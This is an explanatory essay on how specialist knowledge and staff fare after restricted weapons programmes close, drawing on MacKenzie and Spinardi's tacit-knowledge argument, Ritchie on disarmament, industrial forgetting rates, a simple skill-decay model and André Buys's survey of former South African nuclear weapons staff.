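# What happens to specialist knowledge when a restricted weapons programme closes

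## What a closed weapons programme leaves behind

States run some of their weapons research as restricted programmes, whose staff, sites and results they keep secret or under special control. Closure is the formal end of such a programme. It can happen because the government gives up its weapons, loses a war, changes policy, signs a treaty, yields to foreign pressure or ceases to exist. Demolition usually follows, sometimes with inspectors watching. The staff still have their knowledge, and most of them need another job.

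In *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, Agahi (2026) asks what disappears when a country gives up or loses a nuclear weapons programme. South Africa offers an unusually clear case. According to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, it is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them voluntarily. Its government stopped the programme in 1989 and at first meant to keep the programme's existence secret, so it destroyed the hardware and records and took the facilities apart. In a paper for the *Workshop on Legal Cooperation to Control Non-State Nuclear Proliferation* (2011), André Buys of the University of Pretoria writes that this made it harder for international inspectors to verify the dismantlement after the president announced it in 1993, because so little paper and equipment survived. About 400 people who had worked on the weapons over the years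 still had whatever knowledge they remembered.

### Equipment, records, skills and teams

A closed weapons programme leaves behind materials and equipment, records, individual skills, and the working relationships that made those individuals a productive team. Each survives closure differently, and a government that deals thoroughly with one may have little effect on the others.

Disarmament agreements focus on materials and equipment because outsiders can count them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a scale that Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo drew up in 2011 to rank disarmament by the cost and difficulty of rearming. At the low end, a state has dismantled its nuclear devices but kept everything else, including warhead components. At the high end, it has given up both the weapons and the means of producing them. Ritchie would extend the scale further, because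 a state with a mature civil nuclear industry can rearm more easily than a state without one. Much of the equipment is *dual-use*, meaning it can serve both civilian and weapons purposes. South Africa kept its civil nuclear industry, and NTI regards the country's remaining dual-use capabilities as one reason it could still export nuclear technology and know-how.

Records hold *explicit knowledge*, which people can write down and pass on in documents, drawings or code, such as the assembly sheet for a flat-pack wardrobe. A government can burn its files, but it can seldom be certain that it has burned every copy. Files are less useful without experienced people than one might expect. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, recounts what happened when the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory in 1952. The new designers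 were competent, well funded and had access to all the explicit knowledge of the first laboratory, but their first two tests failed. Inexperience may not have been the only cause, since they were also attempting designs quite unlike the older ones, with unfamiliar materials.

They lacked *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people learn by practice and pass on mainly by working alongside others. One example is a joiner's ability to hear that a saw blade has gone dull. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) quotes the standard definition, from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some of it has just never been written down, and some may be impossible to write down.

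Ordinary laboratory science shows that tacit knowledge can be hard to pass on in writing but can later be built into machines. The Berkeley physicists who invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it, yet Dennis relates that builders elsewhere often could not make one work until one of the Berkeley students joined them. When PCR, a chemical method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory also depended on a single technician who had the knack. Manufacturers then built machines that replaced this skill, and laboratories now buy them. An inventory of a programme's tacit knowledge therefore goes out of date, because twenty years after closure anyone with a budget may be able to buy some of what only a handful of people could do at the time.

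Working relations among staff are the least visible thing a closed programme leaves behind. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. A group that size gets things done because its members know whom to ask, whose measurements to trust and who must finish before someone else can start. No single member takes that shared knowledge away when they leave. Ritchie treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions that somebody has to keep funding, staffing and modernising. Once funding and political will decline, the network breaks down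 and becomes steadily harder to rebuild.

Secrecy makes each person more dependent on the rest of the programme. South African managers told staff only what their own tasks required and used cover stories for the rest. Buys writes that workers at the plant that produced the weapons material believed they were making fuel for a research reactor. Someone in that position could leave with all their skills but without knowing they had worked on a weapons programme.

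### What can happen to the staff afterwards

Most former staff look for *adjacent work*, which is permitted work that uses much the same skills as the closed programme. They look for it through the ordinary labour market, with mixed success, and nobody needs to plan the process. *Retention* is a state's deliberate effort to keep former programme staff employed and available, much as a ski resort might pay its lift engineers to paint huts all summer so that they are still there in December. An outside observer can have great trouble telling the two apart, because the difference lies in why the employer wants the person there, and an engineer in a state research institute may do exactly the same work in either case.

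*Redirection* means paying or retraining former weapons specialists to do civilian work. The United States and its partners did this for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. According to Agahi, the aim was to remove the financial pressure on them to sell what they knew, not to make them forget it.

Other governments worry about *reconstitution*, which means restarting a closed programme with its former people, records or equipment. Ritchie distinguishes capacity, the expertise, materials and infrastructure a state would need to reverse its decision, from intent, the political wish to do so. Retaining specialists preserves capacity but may reveal little about intent, since a government also has ordinary reasons to keep good engineers in work. Losing capacity does not rule out a restart. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*,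 argue that if no new generation learns the craft, weapons become in a qualified sense uninvented, and a later programme would partly have to invent them again. Ritchie accepts that skills erode but still thinks a state willing to ignore time, difficulty and cost would probably succeed.

### How programmes close, and who then controls the staff

The manner of closure largely settles who has authority over the staff the next morning, and with it which of these outcomes is likely.

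A government that closes a programme by choice, as South Africa's did, still employs the specialists. It can keep them on to dismantle what they built, move them to other state bodies or lay them off, and its secrecy laws still bind them. This is also largely true when a government ends a programme by policy or treaty. President Nixon renounced offensive biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and the US government went on employing biologists for defensive research. The official who decides whether a project is defensive also decides, in effect, which skills stay in use.

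Defeat can give the victors authority over a weapons programme's specialists. In 1945 the occupying powers in Germany and Japan could detain specialists, question them, hire them or leave them alone, and they did all of these. In Iraq, the government survived its defeat in 1991. UN inspectors gained the right to enter sites and destroy equipment, but Baghdad still employed the specialists.

State collapse may leave nobody firmly in charge of a weapons programme. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its weapons complex was spread across several new and poor countries, and foreign governments gained influence over its scientists by offering to pay them. This was only partly a closure, since Russia kept its nuclear arsenal and many of the institutes shrank without shutting. When a programme closes under outside pressure, the state generally keeps control of its scientists. Western intelligence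 agencies and international inspectors concluded that Iran halted an organised weapons effort in 2003, though Iran denies that it ever had one. Foreign governments could press Tehran over sites and materials, but they had no say in where it employed its physicists.

Staff figures for these cases are scarce. In *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (University of Pretoria, 2007), Buys found no research on what had become of former nuclear weapons staff in any country except Russia. The South African shares in the table come from his own survey, which received 118 replies and included people who left before the closure.

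| Case | Manner of closure | Date | Approximate staff | Main destination of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Defeat | 1945 | Uncertain | Victors' weapons programmes for leading specialists; civilian work at home for others |
| Japan | Defeat | 1945 | Uncertain | Medicine, universities and industry at home |
| United States (biological) | Policy, then treaty | 1969 | Uncertain | Defensive and medical research; other civilian work |
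| South Africa (nuclear) | Choice | 1989 | 230 at closure; 400 over the programme's life | Another firm (35%); transfer within the state groups (32%); unemployment at first (26%) |
| Iraq | Defeat, government intact | 1991 | Uncertain | Other state bodies |
| Soviet Union | State collapse | 1991 | 125,000 in the nuclear weapons enterprises of Russia's closed cities | Home institutes, partly on foreign-funded civilian projects; some emigration to the West |
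| Iran | Outside pressure | 2003 | Uncertain | Universities and defence research bodies |

The dates are less exact than they look in a table. South Africa halted its programme in September 1989, took until 1991 to dismantle the weapons, tried to convert the plant to commercial work, and shut it in 1993. Many staff stayed on the payroll for years after the formal end.

### Why headcount overstates the risk

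The figure of 125,000 caused considerable alarm in the early 1990s. Fifteen years later, Carrigan found that the feared mass exodus of Soviet scientists to states seeking nuclear weapons had never happened, although many did emigrate to the West. This may be partly because most people on a weapons payroll have little to offer a foreign programme. The total includes security officers, accountants and secretaries, as well as technicians whose skills can be found in any large factory.

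South Africa's programme employed roughly 230 people in 1989, about half of whom worked directly on the weapons, according to the University of Pretoria study. Buys later estimated that 55% of the 400 people who worked in the programme over its whole life, or 220, were scientifically or technically qualified and had weapons-specific knowledge that would worry a non-proliferation official. Only 25.9% of the staff who answered the survey said that they had acquired skills so particular to the programme that its end made those skills obsolete. Applied to all 400, that would be about 100 people. The two figures differ partly because an engineer can know something sensitive and still find his training useful elsewhere.

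The University of Pretoria study proposes four factors for identifying critical specialists: profession, seniority, length of service, and time since they served. It ranks engineers and scientists highest for technical knowledge. Length of service matters less after the first few years. Memories fade and the technology ages, though an old design may still suit a buyer who only wants a weapon that works. These proposals are reasoned, but nobody has tested them against cases in which knowledge actually leaked. They would still give a government a starting point for deciding which specialists' files to review first.

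Even at the height of the Cold War, by Dennis's account, the United States had only about 50 nuclear weapons designers with full command of their craft, and the national laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one. People who quote the figure tend to omit his caution that the workers who machined the parts and assembled the weapons had tacit knowledge of their own, without which the designs could not have been built. A foreign programme that hired one brilliant designer would still lack most of what it needed.

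Directing a whole project is a separate skill. The US Army gave its wartime bomb project to Leslie Groves, a general who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, and Dennis credits his skill as a manager with bringing together staff and materials from across the country. People who have run such a project, or seen enough of one to know how the parts fit together, are rarer than people who excel at one part. They must have been rarer still in South Africa's programme, which was tightly compartmentalised. A third of the survey's respondents said they had held management posts, but the study attributes this to people reporting the last job they held, and a section head in a secret plant may have known little about the work outside his section.

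However, counting only the core staff leaves out many of the people involved. Besides its 400 core staff, South Africa's programme had suppliers, subcontractors and support staff, who Buys says probably numbered in the thousands. None of them knew the whole programme, but many had knowledge or capabilities that a foreign programme would want. In the best-documented South African leak, former subcontractors of the state enrichment company later made equipment for the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, some of it bound for Libya. The men whom police arrested in 2004 had never been among the 400.

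## How weapons skills are held and how they fade

After a weapons programme closes, its staff still know how to do the work, but they get little practice, and in time they retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi based their 1995 argument about uninvention on this loss of practice and staff.

In an article reprinted in full in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi questioned the usual view that nobody could uninvent the bomb. They quoted a group of American defence scholars for whom the discovery of nuclear weapons, like that of fire, "lies behind us on the trajectory of history". MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that the physics textbooks would survive, but doubted that textbooks had ever been enough to build a bomb. They looked for evidence in how the weapons spread and in what the designers said about their work.

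### Programmes that tried to copy a working design

If written knowledge were enough, a state with the right materials and a good description of an existing weapon should have been able to build that weapon faster than its inventors did.

Robert Oppenheimer, like his fellow inventor Wigner, expected an easy job. In 1942, shortly before he became director of Los Alamos, he thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

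The Soviet Union then tried to copy the first American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, had supplied a detailed diagram and description of it, and the Soviet team decided that a copy would be safer than its own design. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many. He ended up with many times that number. By Khariton's account, Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work, because the team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

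More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The team also changed the design for safety reasons, so the result was not an exact copy. Each member of the mission had seen only part of Los Alamos, and even when they knew what a finished component should look like, they did not necessarily know how to make it.

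| Country | Start of programme | First successful test | Years taken | Close contact with an earlier design team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No evidence of it |

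Every later programme in the table took longer than the American one, although its scientists knew from the start that a bomb could be built. But MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, usually a much bigger job than the design, and that the countries differed in funding and urgency. These dates therefore don't show how long the design work alone would have taken.

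Pakistan may offer a cleaner comparison. US officials have said that China gave Pakistan the complete design of a successfully tested weapon, and that Pakistan still took several years to master part of it. One official reportedly remarked that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis adds that, according to press reports, China also supplied enough material for two weapons, which would remove the main flaw in the comparison. He thinks the gift made little difference to how quickly Pakistan progressed. This evidence comes from officials and journalists describing a secret programme, so it deserves less confidence than the Soviet and British histories.

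The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded, which is evidence against the view that the skill hardly transfers between countries. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made that step faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge probably matters most for a country's first weapon and less for the next stage.

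### What designers said about their own work

Between 1989 and 1991 the two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. They held no security clearance and asked only about unclassified matters, so they learned about the process of designing a weapon but nothing about the features of any particular one.

By then designers did much of their work with computer programs of up to a million lines. The interviewees did not think these programs had made the old craft explicit. One estimated that the programs accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes for only half. Designers considered a prediction within 25% of the measured result pretty good. For the rest, they relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a calculation to trust. One designer tried to write a classified textbook containing everything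 a designer needed to know, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A recruit with a background in the right kind of physics needed about five years to become useful.

The group held this judgement as much as any individual did. Younger designers took their results to older ones, who had seen many more tests, and nothing went into production without long and sometimes brutal review. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test, and that he had seen men cry when theirs did not.

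The factories relied on judgement too. Parts pick up nicks and scratches, and discarding every marked part would cost too much, so the plants asked the laboratories which flaws mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers were handling 150 to 200 such queries a month for each weapon system. The written specifications had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical product, and individual workers learned how to make up for what was missing. Anyone restarting production from the files would lack what those workers knew.

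Many of these witnesses had an interest in saying that only experienced people with access to tests can judge a weapon, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban described the work in the same way, as did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, in which small errors can have large effects. Simpler designs tolerate larger errors. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what a nuclear power loses when its designers retire, but weaker evidence of what a state would need to rebuild something crude.

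### Why a long pause would mean partial reinvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that skills fade without practice and disappear if the people who have them train no successors. The surviving documents cannot replace the skills, because they were never sufficient on their own. Somebody then has to acquire the skills again by trial and error, and there is no reason in principle why this should be easier the second time. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this with archaeologists who have taught themselves to chip flint tools. The archaeologists can make the tools, but nobody can be sure that they do it the way people did in the Stone Age.

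The article suggests, in brackets, that the pause would have to last "say, two generations". This figure has become associated with the argument, although it was offered as an example and was not derived from any rate of forgetting. It has some logic, since after two generations nobody who had done the work, and hardly anybody they had trained, would still be employed.

MacKenzie and Spinardi make several concessions that weaken the word "uninvention". People in a later programme would know that the task was possible, which would save them much doubt and money. Britain's test in 1952 undermined the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and France committed itself to a programme two years later. Some of the skills also survive in adjacent work, such as civil nuclear power and parts of the conventional arms industry. Equipment can replace other skills, though Iraq bought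 a lot of it before 1991 and was still short of people who could use it well. Finally, they told newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device put together fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. They thought that South Africa had done this to some extent.

These concessions reduce the argument to a claim about delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi liken the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a restart and might give intelligence agencies time to notice it. Dennis, writing for an intelligence audience, similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not stop an illicit programme, but the programme would fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the stronger one suggested by the title of the 1995 article.

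### Many specialist groups, and practice without tests

Benjamin Sims, a social scientist at Los Alamos, replied in 2007 that the argument attributed too much of the skill to designers. A weapons complex consists of many specialist groups, each with its own training and rate of turnover, and getting those groups to work together is itself a skill. He also objected that people who keep working without tests forget some things but also learn different ones.

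Underground nuclear testing depends on many specialist groups working together. The United States stopped testing in 1992, but a 1993 presidential directive required it to remain able to carry out a test within 24 to 36 months of a decision to do so. According to Ritchie, this involved keeping staff permanently at the Nevada site, holding regular exercises and maintaining a list of retired people to call back if necessary. Geoffrey Steeves of the US Air Force counts 15 specialisms that a test would have to bring together, ranging from security and transport to drilling and chemistry.

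With so many groups, small losses add up. Suppose each of the 15 specialisms independently has a 90% chance of still having competent staff. The chance that all 15 do is about 21%. The 90% is made up, but the arithmetic shows why an organisation can look healthy when each group is assessed separately and still be unable to do the job.

In 2021 a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the United States would struggle to meet its own deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It quoted John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who said that testing "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction had apparently come true in less than thirty years, in a rich state that was trying to prevent it. The Department of Energy had been more optimistic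 in 2017, when it planned on 6 to 10 months for a simple test, if it could waive some of the usual procedures, and up to three years for a test with full instruments. Both assessments could be right, because setting off a device is a different task from learning something useful from it.

Sims's other point, about learning different things, fits what happened in the laboratories after 1992. The government paid for new research facilities and computer simulation so that staff could maintain existing warheads without test explosions. Gusterson (2005) calls this the "virtual" period in the laboratories' history, after a "charismatic" and a "routine" one, though he admits that the division is schematic. Physicists had to interpret test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and adapt old programs to new kinds of computer. A physicist who spends a career on this work becomes expert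 in somewhat different subjects from one who retired in 1992.

Such a change can also hide a loss. MacKenzie and Spinardi's older interviewees remembered the voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. Some senior people left during that time, and those who remained came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on certain weapons. Without that test, they would presumably have remained confident. In 1993, when Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future, one of them worried that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons.

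Ritchie places these observations in a broader account of how a weapons complex declines, borrowing a distinction between weak and strong decline from studies of other technologies. In weak decline, nobody makes or uses the technology any more, but the people, equipment and organisations remain, and restarting can be straightforward. In strong decline, so many of them have gone or become disconnected from one another that reassembling them is very hard. Weak decline tends to become strong decline over time unless somebody pays to prevent it.

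Ritchie sees the beginnings of this decline in the United States in the 1990s. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, production sites closed for safety and environmental reasons, and the laboratories struggled to attract and keep staff, who had few chances to practise the full range of design and production skills. Congress, worried about the loss of expertise, ordered a series of inquiries. He is sceptical of plans to disarm while keeping a weapons complex ready for a quick restart, because readiness seems to decay even when a government is paying for it.

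He calls his analysis speculative, since no long-established nuclear power has yet disarmed. The American case can also be read as less hopeful for those who want disarmament to last, because once the US government decided that the decline mattered, it spent heavily and stopped much of the loss.

### A design from the library and a material nobody could remake

Two American episodes come up often in this debate, usually on opposite sides of it.

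The first is the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964 US officials wanted to know how easily another country could join the four that then had nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the Livermore laboratory gave the question to three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about weapons design. They could use only unclassified sources, and they began in the university library, where a US programme to promote peaceful nuclear energy had supplied plenty of material. In 1967, after three years of part-time work, they submitted a design. A weapons designer eventually told them that it would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

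Three novices apparently managed a basic design without ten years of apprenticeship, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such a design requires it. MacKenzie and Spinardi had allowed for this possibility, mentioning reports of undergraduates who drafted roughly feasible designs from public documents. A state may not need the kind of judgement their interviewees described until it wants something more refined.

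The experiment was, however, easier than a real programme in two ways. First, the physicists never had to get a difficult experiment to work. When they wanted to test an idea, they sent a description of the experiment through an intermediary to experienced designers, who worked out what would have happened and sent back the result. Every answer drew on two decades of other people's tests. Second, nobody built the weapon. Nautilus concludes that nuclear material, rather than scientific know-how, was the real obstacle for a new nuclear state. The experiment supports this for design, but it did not examine production, where the Soviet and British teams had met most of their trouble.

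The second episode concerns production and began in the 2000s, when the United States started to refurbish a type of warhead that its submarines carry. It needed more of a secret material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. In a 2009 report on warhead refurbishment, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Remaking Fogbank delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost tens of millions of dollars more than planned.

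Los Alamos later published an account of what had gone wrong. The new material had kept failing to match the old, and staff eventually found that an ingredient was purer than it had been in the 1980s. The original makers had relied on an impurity without knowing that it mattered. This goes beyond tacit knowledge, because no retired worker could have supplied a fact that nobody had ever known. Even perfect records might have omitted it.

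Fogbank is still weak evidence for full uninvention. The United States remade the material within a few years, while the rest of its weapons complex was still running. People also remember the case because it went wrong, so it is a poor guide to the many other components that the same programme remade without attracting attention. It does give a rough idea of how much lost knowledge can slow a programme, since losing the recipe for a single material for two decades delayed one of the best-equipped weapons complexes in the world by about a year.

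### How fast factories forget

None of this shows how fast skills fade. Estimates have to come from civilian industry and wartime manufacturing, where managers recorded how many hours each unit took to build.

Such records usually show a learning curve: the more ships a yard has built, the fewer hours it needs for the next one. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple asked whether old experience counts for as much as new. They used data on Liberty ships, the standardised cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. They let the value of a yard's past output shrink by a constant percentage each month, and found that a rate of about 25% best explained its productivity. At that rate, a yard that built nothing for a year would keep only about 3% of its stock of experience.

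Peter Thompson re-examined that figure in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007). Using fuller records, he estimated a much lower rate, roughly 4% to 6% a month, which would leave about half to three fifths of the experience after a year. The two estimates cover the same ships but differ because of the data and the assumptions about what else was affecting productivity, which is a good reason to distrust any single number for forgetting.

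In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard found a rate close to Thompson's in a different industry. He examined the labour that Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. When orders fell in the 1970s, the company cut production and the labour hours per aircraft rose again, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Benkard estimated that about 61% of the firm's experience survived from one year to the next. Some of the loss probably came from laying off workers and moving those who remained between jobs, since a factory can lose a skill even when the worker who had it still remembers it.

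These industrial studies measure efficiency. A shipyard that has lost most of its experience, in Argote's sense, can still build a ship, but it will need more hours. MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether a later programme could produce a working weapon at all without relearning how. A former weapons programme might lose its efficiency in a few years but keep the basic ability for decades, and the industrial figures would be little help in predicting when it would lose that ability. The figures also come from workforces that kept producing, whereas a closed programme stops.

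### A simple model of decay and renewal

The effect of adjacent work is easier to see with a small model. Let K be a programme's stock of usable skill, starting at 100 on the day it closes. Each year its former staff keep a share r of what they had, and adjacent work renews an amount a:

K(t+1) = rK(t) + a

The table uses r = 0.7, so 30% of the skill disappears every year. It compares former staff who find no related work with those whose new jobs renew 15 points a year.

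| Years after closure | No adjacent work (a = 0) | Some adjacent work (a = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 85 |
| 3 | 34 | 67 |
| 5 | 17 | 58 |
| 10 | 3 | 51 |

The stock falls towards zero if people do no adjacent work. If they do some, it falls quickly at first, then levels off at a/(1 − r), which is 50 here, because the yearly loss of 30% then equals the 15 points that the new jobs restore. The starting level doesn't affect where the stock settles, so in the long run the jobs people take matter more than how good the programme was when it closed.

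All of these values are invented. Nobody has measured r for any weapons skill, and the result depends heavily on it. If r were 0.95, 77 points would remain after five years with no adjacent work, and about 8 after fifty years, or roughly two generations. Benkard's rate of 0.61 would reduce the stock to about 8 in five years. MacKenzie and Spinardi's guess therefore fits a skill that fades much more slowly than productivity in an aircraft factory. This may well be right for someone who spent ten years learning the craft, but there are no data to check it.

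The model also treats skill as a single quantity, which leaves out Sims's point about coordination. A country could keep half its total skill and still have nobody left in one essential group. Using one value for a also assumes that a new job renews exactly the old skill, but an engineer who moves to a civil reactor will keep some abilities sharp, lose others and gain several that weapons work didn't require.

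After closure, the easiest term in the equation for a government to influence is a, because it depends on which jobs the state funds, permits or forbids. A government that wants the skills to disappear will want a to be as close to zero as possible. The specialists generally want it to be high, since jobs that use what they already know tend to pay better.

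## Where staff go when the jobs end: South Africa's nuclear programme

In 2004 André Buys of the University of Pretoria surveyed former staff of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. His survey is the main evidence on what happens to people from a closed nuclear weapons programme in an ordinary labour market. The answers did not clearly support the expectation that former staff would earn more in jobs that used their old skills.

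Buys was studying his own former staff. He joined the Atomic Energy Board, the state's civilian nuclear research body, in 1971, and from 1981 to 1987 he was plant manager of Kentron Circle, the factory west of Pretoria that made the weapons. From 1990 he was general manager for planning at Armscor, the state arms company that owned the factory, and he held a senior job there during the redundancies that many of his former staff resented.

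His background helped him find people. According to his paper for the *Workshop on Legal Cooperation to Control Non-State Nuclear Proliferation*, the contact details in the official personnel files were out of date after thirteen years, so he relied on a list of 295 names kept by an "old boys club" of former employees. He got questionnaires to 258 of these people, and 125 (48%) replied. He removed seven who had never worked on the explosives, which left 118. Because these people had chosen to take part, he gave them the statistical weight of a random sample of 59, which makes the margin of error as large as 13 percentage points.

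About a quarter of the estimated 400 staff were not on the list, and Buys could check only whether the proportion of men among those who replied was similar, which it was. Each questionnaire also carried a reference number that he alone could match to a name. People probably told him the truth about their jobs and pay, but anyone who had sold a secret would have been very unlikely to tell a former boss.

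### Two closures

The people who designed South Africa's first nuclear explosive came from the Board's reactor development division, which lost its main project in 1969 when the government dropped a home-grown power reactor in favour of uranium enrichment. In 1971 a small group from the division began secret research on nuclear explosives, officially for mining and construction. Officials later disagreed about when the purpose became military. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' chronology, *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, President de Klerk dated the decision to 1974, the head of the nuclear corporation to 1977 and Armscor to 1978.

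In 1980 the Board ended its explosives programme, which had about 80 staff at its peak, and Armscor took over the work. A small group of key people moved to the new factory, and the rest stayed and went back to designing civilian reactors. Of the 34 survey respondents from that period, 16 had moved to the factory. Either the group was larger than "small" suggests, or its members were easier to find than the others about 25 years later.

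The factory also needed different specialists. Physicists made up nearly a fifth of the respondents from the reactor division but only about 4% of those from the factory, where a quarter were electrical or electronic engineers. Most of the physics was done by then, and the remaining work was mainly engineering safe and reliable weapons. The closure was easy for those who stayed behind, because they kept the same employer and site and did work they already knew. A few of the Board's scientists continued theoretical studies for the weapons programme. A 1994 account by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, describes them as increasingly discouraged by this lesser role, and some began to leave.

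The second closure took longer. After de Klerk stopped the programme in 1989, Armscor kept most of the staff on because the people who had built the weapons were the obvious choice to dismantle them. That work lasted from July 1990 to September 1991. Armscor also planned to convert the plant to civilian products and non-nuclear military research. It helped that new laboratories were nearly complete when the programme ended and that staff had already started making conventional military components. Building the laboratories and upgrading the original factory had cost 36 million rand in all, about $10 million at the 1994 exchange rate.

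In 1992 the plant, by then called Advena, passed to Denel, a new company the government had set up to run its arms factories commercially. Buys thought the conversion looked promising at first, but it failed, and Denel closed the plant in 1993. A year later, the Institute for Science and International Security still found some commercial work in the buildings, on a smaller scale than the managers had hoped.

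Buys attributes the redundancies to a sharp cut in defence spending. The arms industry's workforce fell from 26,248 in 1989 to 15,210 a few years later, and the nuclear weapons staff were only about 1% of it. The state's nuclear corporation, the other likely employer for them, was shrinking even faster. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994), a partly declassified telegram from April of that year, reported that the corporation's staff had dropped from 8,200 to 2,900 as its subsidies fell. In 1980 the reactor programme had room for the people the factory did not want, but by 1993 neither of the state employers that could use such people was hiring many of them.

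Some of those who lost their jobs gave Buys a different explanation, saying that management had stopped the commercial projects too early and had misled them about the reasons.

If the conversion had succeeded, a weapons team would have stayed together on its old site, selling high-precision goods to whoever wanted them. *A curious conversion*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considered whether one of Advena's products might help another country's weapons programme, and recommended monitoring the plant's output. Foreign funding to move weapons scientists into civilian work, like that given to Soviet scientists in the 1990s, could hardly have rescued Advena, because the government did not admit to the weapons programme until March 1993.

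### Jobs and pay afterwards

On average, people leaving the programme were 37 and had spent seven and a half years in it. Most had come from other state bodies, and only a quarter had ever worked in private business or for themselves. Their incomes after leaving depended heavily on where they went.

| What people did next | Income rose | Income stayed the same | Income fell | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
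| Joined another firm | 43% | 35% | 23% | 40 |
| Transferred within the state groups | 16% | 58% | 26% | 38 |
| Became unemployed, retired or started a business | 8% | 8% | 84% | 38 |

Overall, 44% of respondents earned less after leaving and 22% earned more. The first two rows show that a transfer protected people from a fall in income about as well as a job with another firm did, but gave them much less chance of a rise. A specialist with good prospects elsewhere therefore had a financial reason to leave state employment, which is a problem for a government that hopes to retain its best people by moving them to another department.

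Buys also asked how far people could use what they had learned. A quarter said that their new job was directly related to the old one, and 37.5% that it was somewhat related. Another 23% used only their basic professional training, and 14% used nothing from the programme. In the decay model's terms, a little over three fifths went into work that renewed some of their skills, though nobody had planned this. The question covered only the next job, so the answers reveal little about where people were by 2004.

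Buys then tested whether related jobs paid better. Income fell for 57% of those whose new work was unrelated or used only their basic training, compared with 29% of those in somewhat related work and 39% of those in directly related work. He concluded that there was no proven link. That seems a little hasty, because he did not report the chi-squared test that he ran on his other tables. The test estimates how easily chance could produce such a pattern, and on his figures it gives a probability of about 0.02, low enough to suggest a real link. Halving the sample, as he did for the margin of error, raises the probability to about 0.2, which is hardly any evidence of a link. The survey is too small to settle the matter. Any link would also be odd, since people in directly related jobs were more likely to lose income than those in somewhat related jobs. That may be because many of the directly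 related jobs were with state employers that had little money for pay rises.

Half of those who became unemployed had found work within six months, and 71% within a year. About one in eight was still out of work after four years. The longest spell was 150 months, for someone who by early 2004 had been jobless since around the time of the first redundancies. Better-qualified people in the survey did not find work noticeably faster, but with only 31 cases a difference could easily have gone undetected.

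### Resigning, transferring and being laid off

The largest group, 38% of respondents, lost their jobs in the redundancies that began in 1991. Another 31% transferred and 27% resigned, many of them before the programme ended. Of those the company laid off or retired, 63% went straight into unemployment or retirement, compared with 10% of those who resigned.

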